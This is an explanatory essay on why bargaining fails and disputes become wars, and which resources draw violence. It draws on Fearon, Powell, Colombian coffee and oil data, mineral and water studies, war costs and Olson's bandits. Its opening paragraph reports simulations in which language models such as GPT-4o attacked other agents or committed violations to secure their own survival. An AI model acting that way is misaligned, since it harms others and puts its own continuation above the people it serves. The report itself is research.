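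Language models also bring norms with them, because they learn from text written by people who have norms. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the attacks to patterns of survival reasoning in that text. This may be part of the explanation, but it does not explain why models that all learned from human writing behave differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy about as often as GPT-4o attacked. The further training each company gives its models is a likely reason. DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models on the same base but trained R1 more heavily in reasoning. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, the robot committed 0.67 violations per run with V3 in control and 4.33 with R1. It also lived longer with R1, but it still committed more than four times as many violations per day. This is weak evidence, because each model had only three runs.

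## Why a dispute becomes a war when a bargain would cost less

Suppose the two villages have already bought their rifles and are deciding whether to fight over a spring worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning all of it, and a war would cost each of them 10, whoever wins. Each can therefore expect 40 from fighting, so both would be better off with any division that gives village A between 40 and 60, which is called the bargaining range. If the prize is worth 1, A's chance of winning is p, and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything.

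*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) used this argument to show that several popular explanations of war are incomplete. One is the claim by Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, that war occurs because nothing prevents it. This does not explain why the villages would fight rather than divide the spring, since nothing prevents them from dividing it either. It is also not enough to show that each side expects to gain more from a war than it loses. Each village's chance of winning is worth 50 and the war costs it only 10, yet both would prefer a deal. If A were stronger and won 80 percent of the time, the range of deals that both prefer to war would only move, to between 70 and 90.

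Scarcity does not eliminate the bargains that both villages would prefer to war. If the spring were worth 1,000 and a war still cost each village 10, any division that gave A between 490 and 510 would be better for both than fighting. But this range would be much narrower relative to the spring's value, so a small mistake in the negotiations could lead to war.

Lake and Wan (2025) trace this way of thinking to the economist Ronald Coase's conditions for efficient bargaining, which include a legal framework and perfect information. Under anarchy, the parties have no court to enforce their agreement and may know little about each other's strength. Most of the explanations below start from one of these two problems.

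### Secrets and bluffs

The villages may disagree about who would win. If each believes it has a 70 percent chance and expects war to cost it 10, each will demand at least 60, and no division can satisfy both. At that cost, this happens whenever the two estimates add up to more than 120 percent. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin with such a disagreement, and he blamed much of it on patriotic moods and leaders' habit of surrounding themselves with yes-men. Military analysts can also reach different conclusions simply because battles are hard to predict.

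Fearon set such misperceptions aside because he wanted to know whether fully rational leaders would ever fight. Rational leaders know that an opponent's confidence is a reason to doubt their own. They can disagree about the odds of winning only if each knows something the other does not, and in that case both could gain by sharing what they know. So to explain a war by a lack of information, we also have to explain what stops the leaders from sharing it.

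One obstacle is that each side can gain by bluffing. Suppose A makes a single demand, which B must either accept or fight over. A thinks a war is equally likely to cost B 10 or 40. If A demands 60, B will accept in either case. If A demands 90, B will accept only if its costs are 40. The larger demand gives A an even chance of getting 90 by agreement or 40 from a war, which is 65 on average. A will therefore demand 90, even though this leads to war half the time.

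If B announces that its costs are only 10, A learns nothing, because B would say this whatever its costs were to get A to demand only 60. To be convincing, B has to do something it would be reluctant to do if its costs were high, such as mobilising troops or making a public promise that its leaders would be ashamed to break. These steps can make war more likely, since they make it harder to back down.

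Fearon found this pattern in the crisis of July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia, but German leaders expected Russia to say that whether or not it would fight. Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he hid how firmly it supported Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. The British foreign secretary may not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning.

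A side may also have to hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff estimated an even chance if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. It could not use this knowledge in the negotiations, because the Russians would not have believed a claim of strength alone, and explaining the plan of attack might have made the plan fail.

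Private information explains long wars less convincingly. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and 39 lasted at least ten. After a few years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do. Powell also argues that the theory gives a strange account of the Second World War. It implies that Britain would have satisfied Hitler if it had known what he wanted, but Britain became less willing to make concessions as it learned more about his aims.

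### Goods that cannot be divided

If the villages could not share the spring, they could not agree on a 50–50 split. Fearon accepted this as a possible cause of war but doubted it was common. One side can usually compensate the other with money or with concessions on another issue, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France. The parties can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

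Powell argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot commit to keeping it. If the villages toss a coin for the spring, each can expect 50, compared with 40 from a war with the same odds. But the loser of the toss has nothing and could still expect 40 from fighting. The toss would settle the dispute only if both villages could commit to accepting the result, as companies do when they agree to binding arbitration.

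This argument works if the parties care only about who gets the good. It is weaker for a holy site, where believers may regard the coin toss itself as an insult. Powell cites Hassner's finding that people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible. In such cases, the obstacle may be a shared belief that it is wrong to bargain over the site, which better enforcement would not change.

### When one side is getting weaker

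A bargain can also fail when both sides know the odds of winning a war, if those odds are about to change. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.5 today but will be 0.2 tomorrow. The prize is worth V1 today and V2 tomorrow, and whoever wins a war today gets both V1 and V2. A war costs A the same amount, c, on either day.

If A fights today, it can expect 0.5(V1 + V2) − c. If it waits, the most that B can give it today is the whole of V1. Tomorrow, B will be stronger and will offer A no more than A could get by fighting then, which is 0.2V2 − c. A therefore fights today if

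0.5(V1 + V2) − c > V1 + 0.2V2 − c

which simplifies to

(0.5 − 0.2)V2 > (1 − 0.5)V1

The left side is what A loses tomorrow by waiting, and the right side is the most B can add to A's income today to compensate. The table shows two cases with V1 = 100 and c = 10.

| | V2 = 100 | V2 = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| A's expected income if it fights today | 90 | 190 |
| The most A can get today without fighting | 100 | 100 |
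| What B will leave A tomorrow | 10 | 50 |
| The most A can get by waiting | 110 | 150 |
| Result | Peace | War |

In the first case, B can keep the peace by giving A 80 today, since A will get another 10 tomorrow. In the second case, both villages would prefer an equal split, which would give each 200 instead of the 190 it can expect from a war. But even if A took everything today, it would need at least 90 of tomorrow's 300 to do as well as it would by fighting. B can promise this, but it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger.

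The outcome depends on how the prize changes over time. If it were worth 300 on both dates, B could buy A off today, and peace would hold. The example also assumes that B cannot borrow against tomorrow's income or pay A from other wealth. If a war tomorrow cost A more than a war today, A would have even more reason to fight now. The assumption that B drives the hardest bargain matters less when V2 is 300. B could expect 230 from a war tomorrow, so it would never leave A more than 70, and A would get at most 170 by waiting, which is still less than 190.

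Political scientists call a war that a declining side starts for this reason a preventive war. Fearon stressed that the declining side may fear the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack. After taking Kuwait in 1990, for example, Iraq could have gained a great deal of bargaining power from controlling more of the world's oil, though it was not going to invade the United States. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. His claim is suggestive, but leaders who want to conquer a neighbour also have good reason to call the war preventive.

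A shift in power is more likely to cause war when it is large and sudden. In Powell's version, two states divide territory in every future period, and war destroys a fraction d of its value. If the states are very patient, the declining side fights when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d). If war would destroy 10 percent of the value, a sudden fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If war would destroy half, no fall is large enough. A slow decline is less dangerous because the rising side can compensate the declining side for each small loss as it happens. Powell mentions uneven economic growth and political development as causes of such shifts, and advanced AI may become another.

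A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon sees an example in the old European practice of "compensation," in which states that gained territory let their rivals gain some too.

Bargaining can itself shift the balance of power when the disputed good is a source of military strength, as the Golan Heights were in 1967. In a model that Powell discusses, the states never fight if each small concession changes the odds of winning only slightly, even though a state might fear that conceding anything would lead to endless further demands. The danger of war arises when giving up a little land changes the odds a lot, as it can with a mountain pass.

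### The security dilemma and first strikes

Two states that want nothing from each other may still arm out of fear, a motive Hobbes called diffidence in *Leviathan*. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. When Germany built a fleet, Britain saw a threat of invasion.

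Jervis argued that the security dilemma is less severe when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and when defence is easier than attack. Suppose one dollar of defence offsets two dollars of attack. If one state adds $8 million to its forces, its neighbour can restore its own safety with $4 million, the first state can respond with $2 million, and the arms race dies out. If it takes two dollars of defence to offset one of attack, the same $8 million leads to responses of $16 million and then $32 million.

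Jervis compared some of these situations to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each would rather share the stag than chase a rabbit alone, but a hunter who doubts the others may go after the rabbit. Fearon thought that two states with only this problem could easily solve it by talking. He also objected that an arms race does not by itself explain why the parties cannot find a bargain, so the security dilemma explains arms spending better than it explains war.

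A dispute becomes more dangerous when there is an advantage in attacking first. In the example of the spring worth 100, with war costs of 10 each, if whichever village attacks first wins 55 percent of the time, attacking first is worth 45 on average. Each village then needs at least 45 to prefer peace, so the range of stable divisions shrinks from 40–60 to 45–55. If the attacker wins 60 percent of the time, only an equal split is stable. At 70 percent, each village needs 60, so no division can keep both from attacking. Both would still prefer an equal split to a war, but neither could trust the other to keep it. A war that starts because each side wants to strike first is called a pre-emptive war.

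Powell showed that a first-strike advantage is also a problem of shifting power, because a village that chooses to negotiate gives its neighbour the chance to strike first. Fearon doubted that such an advantage is often large enough to cause war by itself. In 1914, European leaders believed strongly in attacking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that summer. Fearon thought it more likely that the advantage had narrowed the range of bargains both sides would accept, leaving less room for bluffs and mistakes.

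Better offensive weapons do not always make war more likely. If they raise the chances of both total victory and total defeat, without helping whoever attacks first, states that care most about survival may become more cautious. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) also argues that a greater offensive advantage can lead to better outcomes. Its model extends the one in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018), where states can agree to limit their arms only as far as the risk of attack allows.

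### Leaders who do not pay for the war

So far, the example has treated each village as one person who bears all the costs of fighting. In practice, soldiers and civilians bear most of them. If A's leader ignores the village's losses, A will demand at least 50 instead of 40, and the range shrinks to 50–60. If B's leader also ignores B's losses, only an equal split remains. Callous leaders therefore make war more likely, but neither would refuse an equal split unless they gained something from the war itself.

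Staying in power is one such gain. Powell describes a state with two factions, where the one in power decides whether to fight. Suppose that faction takes all of the state's income while it rules and gets nothing after losing office. It has an even chance of staying in power if it settles, and a 90 percent chance if it wins a war. Each state has an even chance of winning, and 80 of the disputed 100 would survive the war. The faction can expect 0.5 × 0.9 × 80 = 36 from fighting. A settlement is worth half its face value to the faction, so it will demand at least 72. The other state can expect 40 from a war, so it will offer no more than 60, and the two states fight.

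The present rulers and the opposition would together be better off with a settlement. The opposition could promise to share its income with the rulers if it came to power, but nobody could make it keep that promise. This is another commitment problem, but within one of the states. Fearon left domestic politics out of his theory but considered it very important in practice.

### Why a long future can favour either peace or war

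In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell uses this example to show that, even without a sudden shift in power, a state may attack an enemy it could deter if war would cost less than deterring it forever.

In the earlier example of villages that shared their income every year, patience supported peace because the victim of an attack could fight back for years. A large first-strike advantage can remove that deterrent. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers, each of whom can shoot the other in the back. Neither can deter the other by threatening to retaliate after being killed, however long they expect to live in the same town.

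Garfinkel and Skaperdas studied a dispute in which the winner eliminates the loser and no longer needs to arm. Suppose the spring yields 100 this year and 100 next year, and a war now would destroy 10 percent of each year's yield. The villages have already armed for this year. If they settle, each gets 50 now but must arm again next year. With m at 1 and a settlement that splits the gains from avoiding war, each will spend 22.5 on arms next year and have 27.5 left, so peace is worth 77.5 to each village over the two years. A war gives each an even chance of 180, which is worth 90. No division of this year's water can make both prefer peace, because the total left to consume is 180 after a war and 155 under peace.

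Impatience would prevent this war. If the villages valued a unit of next year's income at only a fifth of a unit today, peace would be worth 55.5 and war 54. More generally, if λ is the value of next year's income relative to this year's and φ is the share that survives a war, the villages fight when

φ > (1 + λ) / (1 + λ + λm/2)

If m is 1 and both years matter equally, they fight when more than 80 percent of the goods would survive. The less they care about next year, the closer this threshold gets to 100 percent.

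The villages would do better still if they could agree not to arm next year. Each would then have 100 over the two years, more than the 90 it can expect from a war. They fight because neither can trust the other to stay unarmed, even though both know exactly how strong the other is.

Patient rivals are therefore more likely to keep the peace if the loser of a war can recover and retaliate, but more likely to fight if one victory would end the dispute permanently. The gain from such a victory is probably smaller than in Garfinkel and Skaperdas's example, because a real victor usually has other neighbours and must keep arming against them.

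## Which resources draw violence: oil, minerals, crops and water

A higher price for a good can make fighting either more or less attractive. When coffee sells well, workers earn more by picking it, so armed groups find it harder to recruit them. Economists call this the opportunity cost effect. But a higher price also makes the harvest more worth stealing, which gives people a reason to fight over it (the rapacity effect).

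Ernesto Dal Bó and Pedro Dal Bó built a model to work out which effect is stronger. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas 2008), an early draft of a study of Colombia, sets it out. The economy has one industry that uses mostly labour, such as coffee, and one that uses mostly capital, such as oil. Workers can also join an armed band, which produces nothing and takes a share of everyone else's income. A bigger band takes a bigger share, but each new recruit adds less than the one before.

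Suppose there are 100 workers and 100 units of capital, a worker earns w, and a unit of capital earns r. A band of F fighters takes the share F/(F + 140) of all income. People join until a fighter's takings equal what a worker has left after the theft:

(100r + (100 − F)w) / (F + 140) = 140w / (F + 140)

This simplifies to

F = 100r/w − 40

When the wage (w) is 1 and the earnings of capital (r) are 0.5, there are 10 fighters. If both doubled, there would still be 10, because robbery and honest work would both pay twice as much. A price change therefore affects the number of fighters only if it changes what capital earns relative to labour.

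Suppose a sack of coffee takes 4 units of labour and 2 of capital, a barrel of oil takes 1 unit of labour and 8 of capital, and both sell for 5. Competition keeps each price equal to the cost of production.

| | Wage | Earnings of a unit of capital | Fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.00 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Coffee price rises by 10% | 1.13 | 0.48 | 3 |
| Oil price rises by 10% | 0.97 | 0.57 | 19 |

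When the price of coffee rises, growers bid up wages. Oil companies then have to pay their workers more although the price of oil has not changed, so less is left for the owners of capital. A higher oil price has the opposite effect. Wages fall and the owners of capital earn more, so the band has more to steal and its recruits give up less by joining. The model therefore predicts that higher prices for labour-intensive goods reduce conflict and that higher prices for capital-intensive goods increase it.

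Dal Bó and Dal Bó assume that more theft means more violence. They do not explain why the owners of an oil field would fight an armed band instead of paying it to stay away, so their model needs to be combined with an explanation of why such bargains fail.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Colombia's civil war is a good test of the prediction because armed groups there both hired rural workers and stole from producers. Right-wing paramilitaries reportedly paid more than the official minimum wage. The FARC, the largest left-wing guerrilla group, seldom paid regular wages but gave its members food and clothing. People called the country's main oil pipeline "the flute" because thieves had drilled so many holes in it.

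Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used records of more than 21,000 violent events between 1988 and 2005. The records came from 25 newspapers and from Catholic priests, who reported on remote areas that journalists rarely visited. They compared 978 municipalities to see whether violence changed more in places that produced a lot of coffee or oil when the price of that good moved. This design removes the influence of a municipality's permanent features, such as mountainous terrain, and of anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

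Violence could also have affected prices. Colombia was the world's second-largest coffee exporter for most of the period, so fighting in its coffee regions could have reduced the harvest and raised the world price. Dube and Vargas therefore used only the part of the price movement that they could predict from the exports of Brazil, Vietnam and Indonesia. Farmers might also have planted less coffee in dangerous areas, so they used rainfall and temperature to predict where coffee would grow. Oil was simpler because Colombia had less than 1 percent of the world export market. For each municipality, they used oil production in 1988, before the price changes they were studying.

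The table shows their estimates for the average producing municipality, compared with municipalities that did not produce the good.

| | Coffee price falls by about half, 1997–2003 | Oil price nearly quadruples, 1998–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Guerrilla attacks | 18% more | No clear change |
| Paramilitary attacks | 31% more | 14% more |
| Clashes between armed groups | 22% more | No clear change |
| Deaths | 14% more | No clear change |
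| Wages | About a third lower | No clear change |
| Local government revenue | No clear change | Higher |

Dube and Vargas describe the price changes as 68 and 137 percent, but these figures are differences in logarithms, which overstate percentage falls and understate percentage rises.

The last two rows bear on why violence increased. Where coffee was important, people earned less and worked about a quarter fewer hours, so they gave up less by joining an armed group. In the oil municipalities, local governments received more in royalties, and paramilitaries kidnapped more politicians and community leaders, as one would expect if the paramilitaries wanted that money. The evidence on wages is weaker than the evidence on attacks. The effect of coffee prices on wages is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and the estimate for oil is too imprecise to rule out a rise in wages.

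Dube and Vargas also tested other explanations. One was that farmers who could no longer live off coffee switched to coca, the raw material of cocaine, and brought drug violence to their area. Satellite images showed no extra coca planting in the coffee municipalities. Another was that local governments in oil areas hired the paramilitaries as guards. In that case, the increase in violence should have been larger where parties friendly to the paramilitaries controlled the council, but it was not. Paramilitary massacres also increased, which guard work would not easily explain.

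Violence also fell when the prices of sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco rose, and increased when the prices of coal and gold rose. The evidence for the crops is only a correlation, because the figures on where farmers grew them date from 2005, by which time years of violence may have changed what they planted.

The direction of the coffee effect seems more certain than its size. In their 2008 draft, Dube and Vargas estimated that the fall in coffee prices led to only 4 percent more guerrilla attacks and 7 percent more paramilitary attacks. For the main results in the published study, they used climate to predict where coffee grows, which they had done only as a check in the draft. This change may explain much of the difference between the coffee estimates. The oil estimate hardly changed.

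Comparisons between municipalities also cannot show whether violence increased overall or only moved. If guerrillas left a cattle region for a coffee region because recruits there had become cheaper, violence would fall in the cattle region and rise in the coffee region. This would appear as an effect of the coffee price, even if the country as a whole were no more violent.

The basic model also has only one kind of fighter, so it cannot explain why oil prices affected the paramilitaries and not the guerrillas. Nelson (2023) found a similar difference with coffee, and argued from data on two Colombian rebel groups that the link between farm income and violence holds only for the strongest group in a region. Some goods, such as coca, do not fit neatly into either category. Coca employs many farm workers but is also valuable to armed groups, so a higher price could raise or reduce violence.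 *Cultivation and competition in Colombia* (Stoelinga, 2023) set out to measure the two effects separately.

### Mines and giant oil fields

If the rapacity effect is general, rising mineral prices should bring violence to mining areas in other countries too. In *This Mine is Mine! How Minerals Fuel Conflicts in Africa*, Berman, Couttenier and colleagues divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres on a side and combined the locations of mines for 14 minerals with records of conflict from 1997 to 2010. They found that mining increased local conflict when world prices rose, and estimated that the rise in mineral prices over the period might explain up to a quarter of the average level of violence across African countries.

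That figure is extrapolated from a local effect, and the "up to" matters. It would be too high if the mines mostly attracted fighters who would otherwise have fought elsewhere. But the total could also be larger, because Berman and colleagues found that armed groups that gained control of a mining area went on to spread violence beyond it. Unlike the prize in a simple contest, a mine provides income that its owner can use to pay for the next fight, as armed groups in eastern Congo have done by taxing miners.

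Their data end in 2010, before electric cars created much of today's demand for lithium and cobalt. The theory's prediction for these minerals depends on how they are mined. A mechanised mine employs few people, so a boom there should resemble Colombia's oil boom. Where thousands of people dig by hand, higher prices also raise what they can earn from peaceful work. The evidence on gold is a reason not to rely too heavily on this distinction. Higher gold prices went with more violence in Colombia, even though people can dig gold by hand, as they did in California.

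Skaperdas and Vaidya report two of the main results from country-level studies of oil. Caselli, Morelli and Rohner looked at pairs of countries and found that conflict was three times as likely when only one country had oil, and had it very near the border, as when neither had any. Lei and Michaels studied 193 countries from 1946 to 2008. They found that discovering a giant oil field raised the probability of armed conflict inside the country by 5 to 8 percentage points within four to eight years, from a baseline of about 10 percent.

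The result on borders makes sense if we think of oil as only partly excludable. An invader can reach a field near the border without conquering the rest of the country. If only one country has oil, its neighbour also has much to gain and no oil of its own to lose. Because geology determines where oil is, comparing countries by the location of their oil is more convincing than comparing rich and poor countries. The comparison is still imperfect, since companies choose where to explore and governments may have considered oil when they agreed on a border.

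Discoveries are useful to researchers because nobody can predict exactly when a company will find a giant field. Studies that compare how much countries depend on oil have a problem with reverse causation, since a country at war may depend on oil only because the fighting has ruined its farms and factories. Economists have not settled whether valuable resources increase the risk of civil war as a whole. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2021), in *The role of markets on resource conflicts*, list three cross-country studies that find they do, including the one by Lei and Michaels, and three that question this.

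The delay of four to eight years may occur because companies need time to develop a field and rebels wait until there is something to steal. But rebels may also have a reason to fight before the oil flows. After a discovery, they can expect the government to have more money for its army soon, so they may attack before they become much weaker, just as a declining state may start a preventive war. Separating these explanations would require knowing whether the fighting began before or after oil production started.

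Even after a giant discovery, the probability of internal conflict is only 15 to 18 percent on these figures. The effect was larger in countries that had recently had a conflict or a coup. A valuable resource therefore seems to increase the risk of conflict mainly where people already have trouble keeping agreements, although past conflict could also matter because it leaves behind weapons and armed groups.

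Oil disputes between states can last for decades without a war. Skaperdas and Vaidya mention the five countries around the Caspian Sea, which have not agreed on a formula for dividing the rights to its oil. In the South China Sea, seven governments have competed for areas that may contain oil, through diplomacy and some minor armed incidents.

### Rain and water

Poor harvests provide another test of the opportunity cost effect. It is hard to tell from growth rates alone whether poverty causes war, because war also causes poverty. In 2004, Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti therefore used changes in rainfall to predict economic growth in sub-Saharan Africa, where many people live off rain-fed crops. Civil war can reduce growth, but it cannot cause a drought. They found that low growth increases the risk of civil war, which agrees with the evidence from Colombian coffee.

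Economists call a variable used in this way an instrument. Rainfall works as an instrument only if it affects conflict through economic growth alone, which may not be true. Heavy rain can make roads impassable for soldiers, and a drought can send herders onto other people's land. A failed harvest also reduces a government's tax revenue, so rebels may face a weaker army just as recruiting becomes easier. In that case growth still matters, but not only because workers have less to lose.

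Studies of water find large effects too. Unfried and colleagues found in 2022 that when the amount of water in an area fell by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, the local likelihood of social conflict more than tripled. Social conflict includes protests and riots as well as fighting between communities, so the result does not mean that droughts triple the risk of war.

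Predictions about water wars between states are more speculative. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite De Bruin's observation that tension between Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt rose after Ethiopia's great dam on the Nile began operating in February 2022. De Bruin also suggested that 920 million people in Africa will live in river basins with a high or very high risk of conflict by 2050 if countries do not change how they manage shared rivers. Most of those people might never see any fighting.

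A drought lowers farmers' earnings and also makes water scarcer. The rainfall studies therefore do not establish whether people fight because their work pays less or because they don't have enough water. The second explanation conflicts with the simplest form of the rapacity effect, which implies that people fight less when there is less to take.

### Scarcity or abundance

The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon argued in the 1990s that shortages of farmland, water, forests and fish contribute to violence, mostly within countries. Critics objected that he had chosen cases with both shortage and violence. Such cases can show how a shortage might lead to violence, but not how often people get through a shortage peacefully. Meanwhile, economists who studied oil and diamonds were finding that abundance led to violence.

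Dickson and colleagues show that both can be right, because scarcity has a different effect on goods that people can buy at a fixed price than on goods they have to obtain locally. Take the two villages that compete for a spring, with m equal to 1. Suppose the spring yields R units of water and one more unit is worth v to each village. In equilibrium, each village spends

g = Rv/4

on arms. If the spring yields 100 units and each is worth 1, this gives 25, as before.

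A drought halves the yield to 50. If the villages can buy and sell any amount of water at a price of 1 in a distant market, v stays at 1, the spring is worth half as much, and each village spends 12.5 on arming. If no water comes in from outside, each remaining unit becomes more valuable. If v rises to 1.5, each village spends 18.75, which is still less than the 25 it spent before the drought. If v rises to 3, each spends 37.5. Scarcity increases arming whenever the value of a unit more than doubles as the quantity halves. Demand is then inelastic, meaning that people cut their use of the good only a little when its price rises a lot.

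This simplifies the argument. In Dickson and colleagues' model, people divide their time between fighting over one good and producing another, and those in a small local market know that their choices affect the price. Where there is no market, v measures need instead of money. A family close to starving will risk more for a sack of grain than a well-fed family would.

Dickson and colleagues sort contested goods by the kind of market they have. Oil, minerals and diamonds sell on world markets. Drinking water usually has a local market, and so does farmland if ownership is secure. Subsistence food often has no market, and neither does land where property rights are too weak for buyers to be sure of keeping it. Oil should therefore draw violence when it is abundant, and pasture in a remote valley when it is scarce. A good can also change category, for instance when a famine causes the local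 food market to collapse.

Some evidence supports this. Dickson and colleagues cite Verpoorten's finding that, in the Rwandan civil war, localities with less land per person had more killings. They also cite studies of communal land in Ethiopia and Kenya, where people fight during droughts. These results are hard to explain if people fight only when land becomes more productive. But they do not prove that need was the reason, because crowded districts may differ from less crowded ones in many other ways.

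The opportunity cost effect can also reverse. When yields fall, an hour of farm work produces less, which should make fighting more attractive. But a family that must grow its own food may respond by working longer hours, leaving less time to fight. Dickson and colleagues suggest that this could account for Koren's 2018 finding that higher farm yields increase conflict. Koren argued instead that armed groups go where they can feed their troops. Both explanations fit the finding, but in Koren's the fighters come from elsewhere, so a good harvest in one district might mean less violence in the next.

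A change in food prices can make one kind of fighting more likely and another less likely within the same country. McGuirk and Burke distinguished fighting over land from fighting over the food it produces. When food prices rise, people who mainly buy their food have more reason to take it by force. When prices fall, farm work pays less, and people have less to lose by fighting over land. Berman, Couttenier and Soubeyran found that expensive fertiliser also gives farmers with little land of their own a reason to seize other people's.

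Studies that use local prices can also misidentify the cause of violence. In Dickson and colleagues' model, a water shortage leads people to spend more time fighting and less time producing other goods, which changes the price of water. If violence and the price of water both rise in an isolated valley, a study could therefore find a strong correlation and wrongly conclude that the higher price caused the violence. World prices avoid this problem, which is one reason so many of the best studies use them. As a result, the best evidence is about oil, minerals and export crops, and it may not apply to wells and grazing land.

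In 2012, Acemoglu and colleagues studied how scarcity could lead to war between a country that exports a finite resource and one that imports it. As the exporter uses up its reserves, the price rises. If demand is inelastic, it rises so fast that the remaining stock is worth more than the larger stock was before. The importer's reason to invade therefore grows over time, and war may become unavoidable.

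Competition between oil companies can make war more likely, because each company is too small to affect the risk by itself and so none holds back to prevent it. The exporting government can sometimes keep the peace by limiting how fast companies extract the resource and what they charge, but in other cases these controls can cause a war that would not have happened in a competitive market. Both countries would gain if the exporter could commit to future deliveries and the importer could commit not to attack. The model is therefore another example of a commitment problem. Scarcity makes it worse over time unless demand is elastic, in which case the remaining stock loses value as it shrinks and the reason to invade weakens.

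### What conflict costs

Estimates of the damage from war have improved in the past two years because researchers now compare countries at war with similar countries that remained at peace. In *The Economic Consequences of War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) found that conflict reduced a country's GDP by 13 percent on average, with no recovery after ten years. Another version of the paper gives an average loss of 12 percent over ten years, with 18 percent for civil wars and 10 percent for wars between states. Skaperdas and Vaidya, who cite the 13 percent figure, give a loss of 20 percent for civil wars.

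The second version includes 135 conflicts over 75 years. Benmelech and Monteiro compared each country that took part with countries in the same region that had no conflict from five years before the war began until ten years after. GDP was 3.3 percent lower than in the peaceful countries at the start and 16 percent lower after a decade. Bank lending fell by 20 percent, probably because damaged property is poor security for a loan. This could hold back rebuilding even where new factories would be a good investment. Investment fell by nearly 20 percent in civil wars and hardly changed in wars between states.

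A country heading for economic trouble may also be heading for war. Benmelech and Monteiro checked for this and found that the countries that went to war had not been falling behind beforehand. This makes the estimates more credible, but a political crisis could still have started both the war and the decline in the same year. The sample also excludes countries involved in another conflict around the same time, so it covers only 37 percent of conflict episodes. Losses may differ in countries that go from one war to the next.

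Wars between states also look cheaper because Benmelech and Monteiro include countries that sent troops to fight abroad. Studies of the places where the fighting happened give somewhat different figures. In *The Price of War*, Federle, Meier and Müller used 150 years of data from 60 countries and found that output fell by close to 10 percent and consumer prices rose by about 20 percent in the country where a war of average intensity took place. Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026) at the International Monetary Fund estimated an output loss of about 7 percent over five years. They also found that neighbouring countries and trading partners had small, temporary losses.

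Estimates for civil wars vary even more. Skaperdas and Vaidya report one average estimate of 9.1 percent of GDP and another of 17.5 percent of GDP per person for each year of war. For Burundi's war of 1993 to 2003, the estimate is 34 percent a year. Some countries do recover. Twenty-five years after the American bombing of Vietnam, the most heavily bombed regions were no poorer than the others. Miguel and Roland's comparison would miss any damage that all regions shared, but it suggests that a region can eventually recover from the destruction of its buildings. They thought that good government and social cohesion had helped.

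Balima and colleagues found that the number of conflicts reached historic highs in the past decade, mostly because of fighting within states. In 2024, more than 35 countries had a conflict on their own territory.

For countries at peace, the main cost of insecurity is military spending. According to SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm research institute, governments spent $2,887 billion on their armed forces in 2025, or 2.5 percent of world GDP. This was the highest total it had recorded, and spending had risen for eleven years in a row. The true cost is probably higher, because official figures can leave out intelligence services and the long-term care of veterans. Nobody can say how much of this money goes to guarding oil, minerals or water, since the same armies also protect people and borders. The estimates of war damage likewise include many conflicts in which natural resources played little part.

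## What a seized good yields: plunder, taxation and conquest

An armed group that captures a village can strip it and leave, or stay and take a share of every harvest. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) called groups that leave "roving bandits" and groups that stay "stationary bandits". Olson arrived at the distinction while reading about China in the 1920s. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed the people in his territory heavily, but he also defeated a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in the territory apparently preferred Feng, even though he robbed them year after year and White Wolf would soon have moved on.

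Olson argued that a bandit who stays has a reason to leave people something. If several bands roam a valley, restraint is pointless because the next band will take whatever the last one left. People then have little reason to plant, and soon there is little to steal. A bandit who keeps the others out and takes a predictable share can collect from a much larger harvest.

### Why a thief might take less

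Suppose a valley produces 100(1 − t) a year when its ruler takes a share t of the output. People work less as the tax rises, and at 100 percent they stop. The ruler's income is

100t(1 − t)

which is highest at a tax rate of 50 percent. The valley then produces 50 and the ruler gets 25. At 70 percent, the ruler would get only 21.

The ruler could also wait for the harvest and seize all 50, after which nobody would plant again. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of income next year. Taxing the valley forever is worth

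25 + 25δ + 25δ² + … = 25 / (1 − δ)

This is at least 50 if δ is at least ½, so a ruler who values next year's income at least half as much as this year's will tax instead of plundering.

The discount factor depends on security as well as patience. A ruler who cares as much about next year as this one, but has only a 40 percent chance of surviving each year, has a δ of 0.4 and gains more by seizing the harvest. A ruler who collects taxes can therefore turn to plunder when rivals are strong. Olson saw this in the many monarchs who confiscated property, repudiated their debts or debased the coinage.

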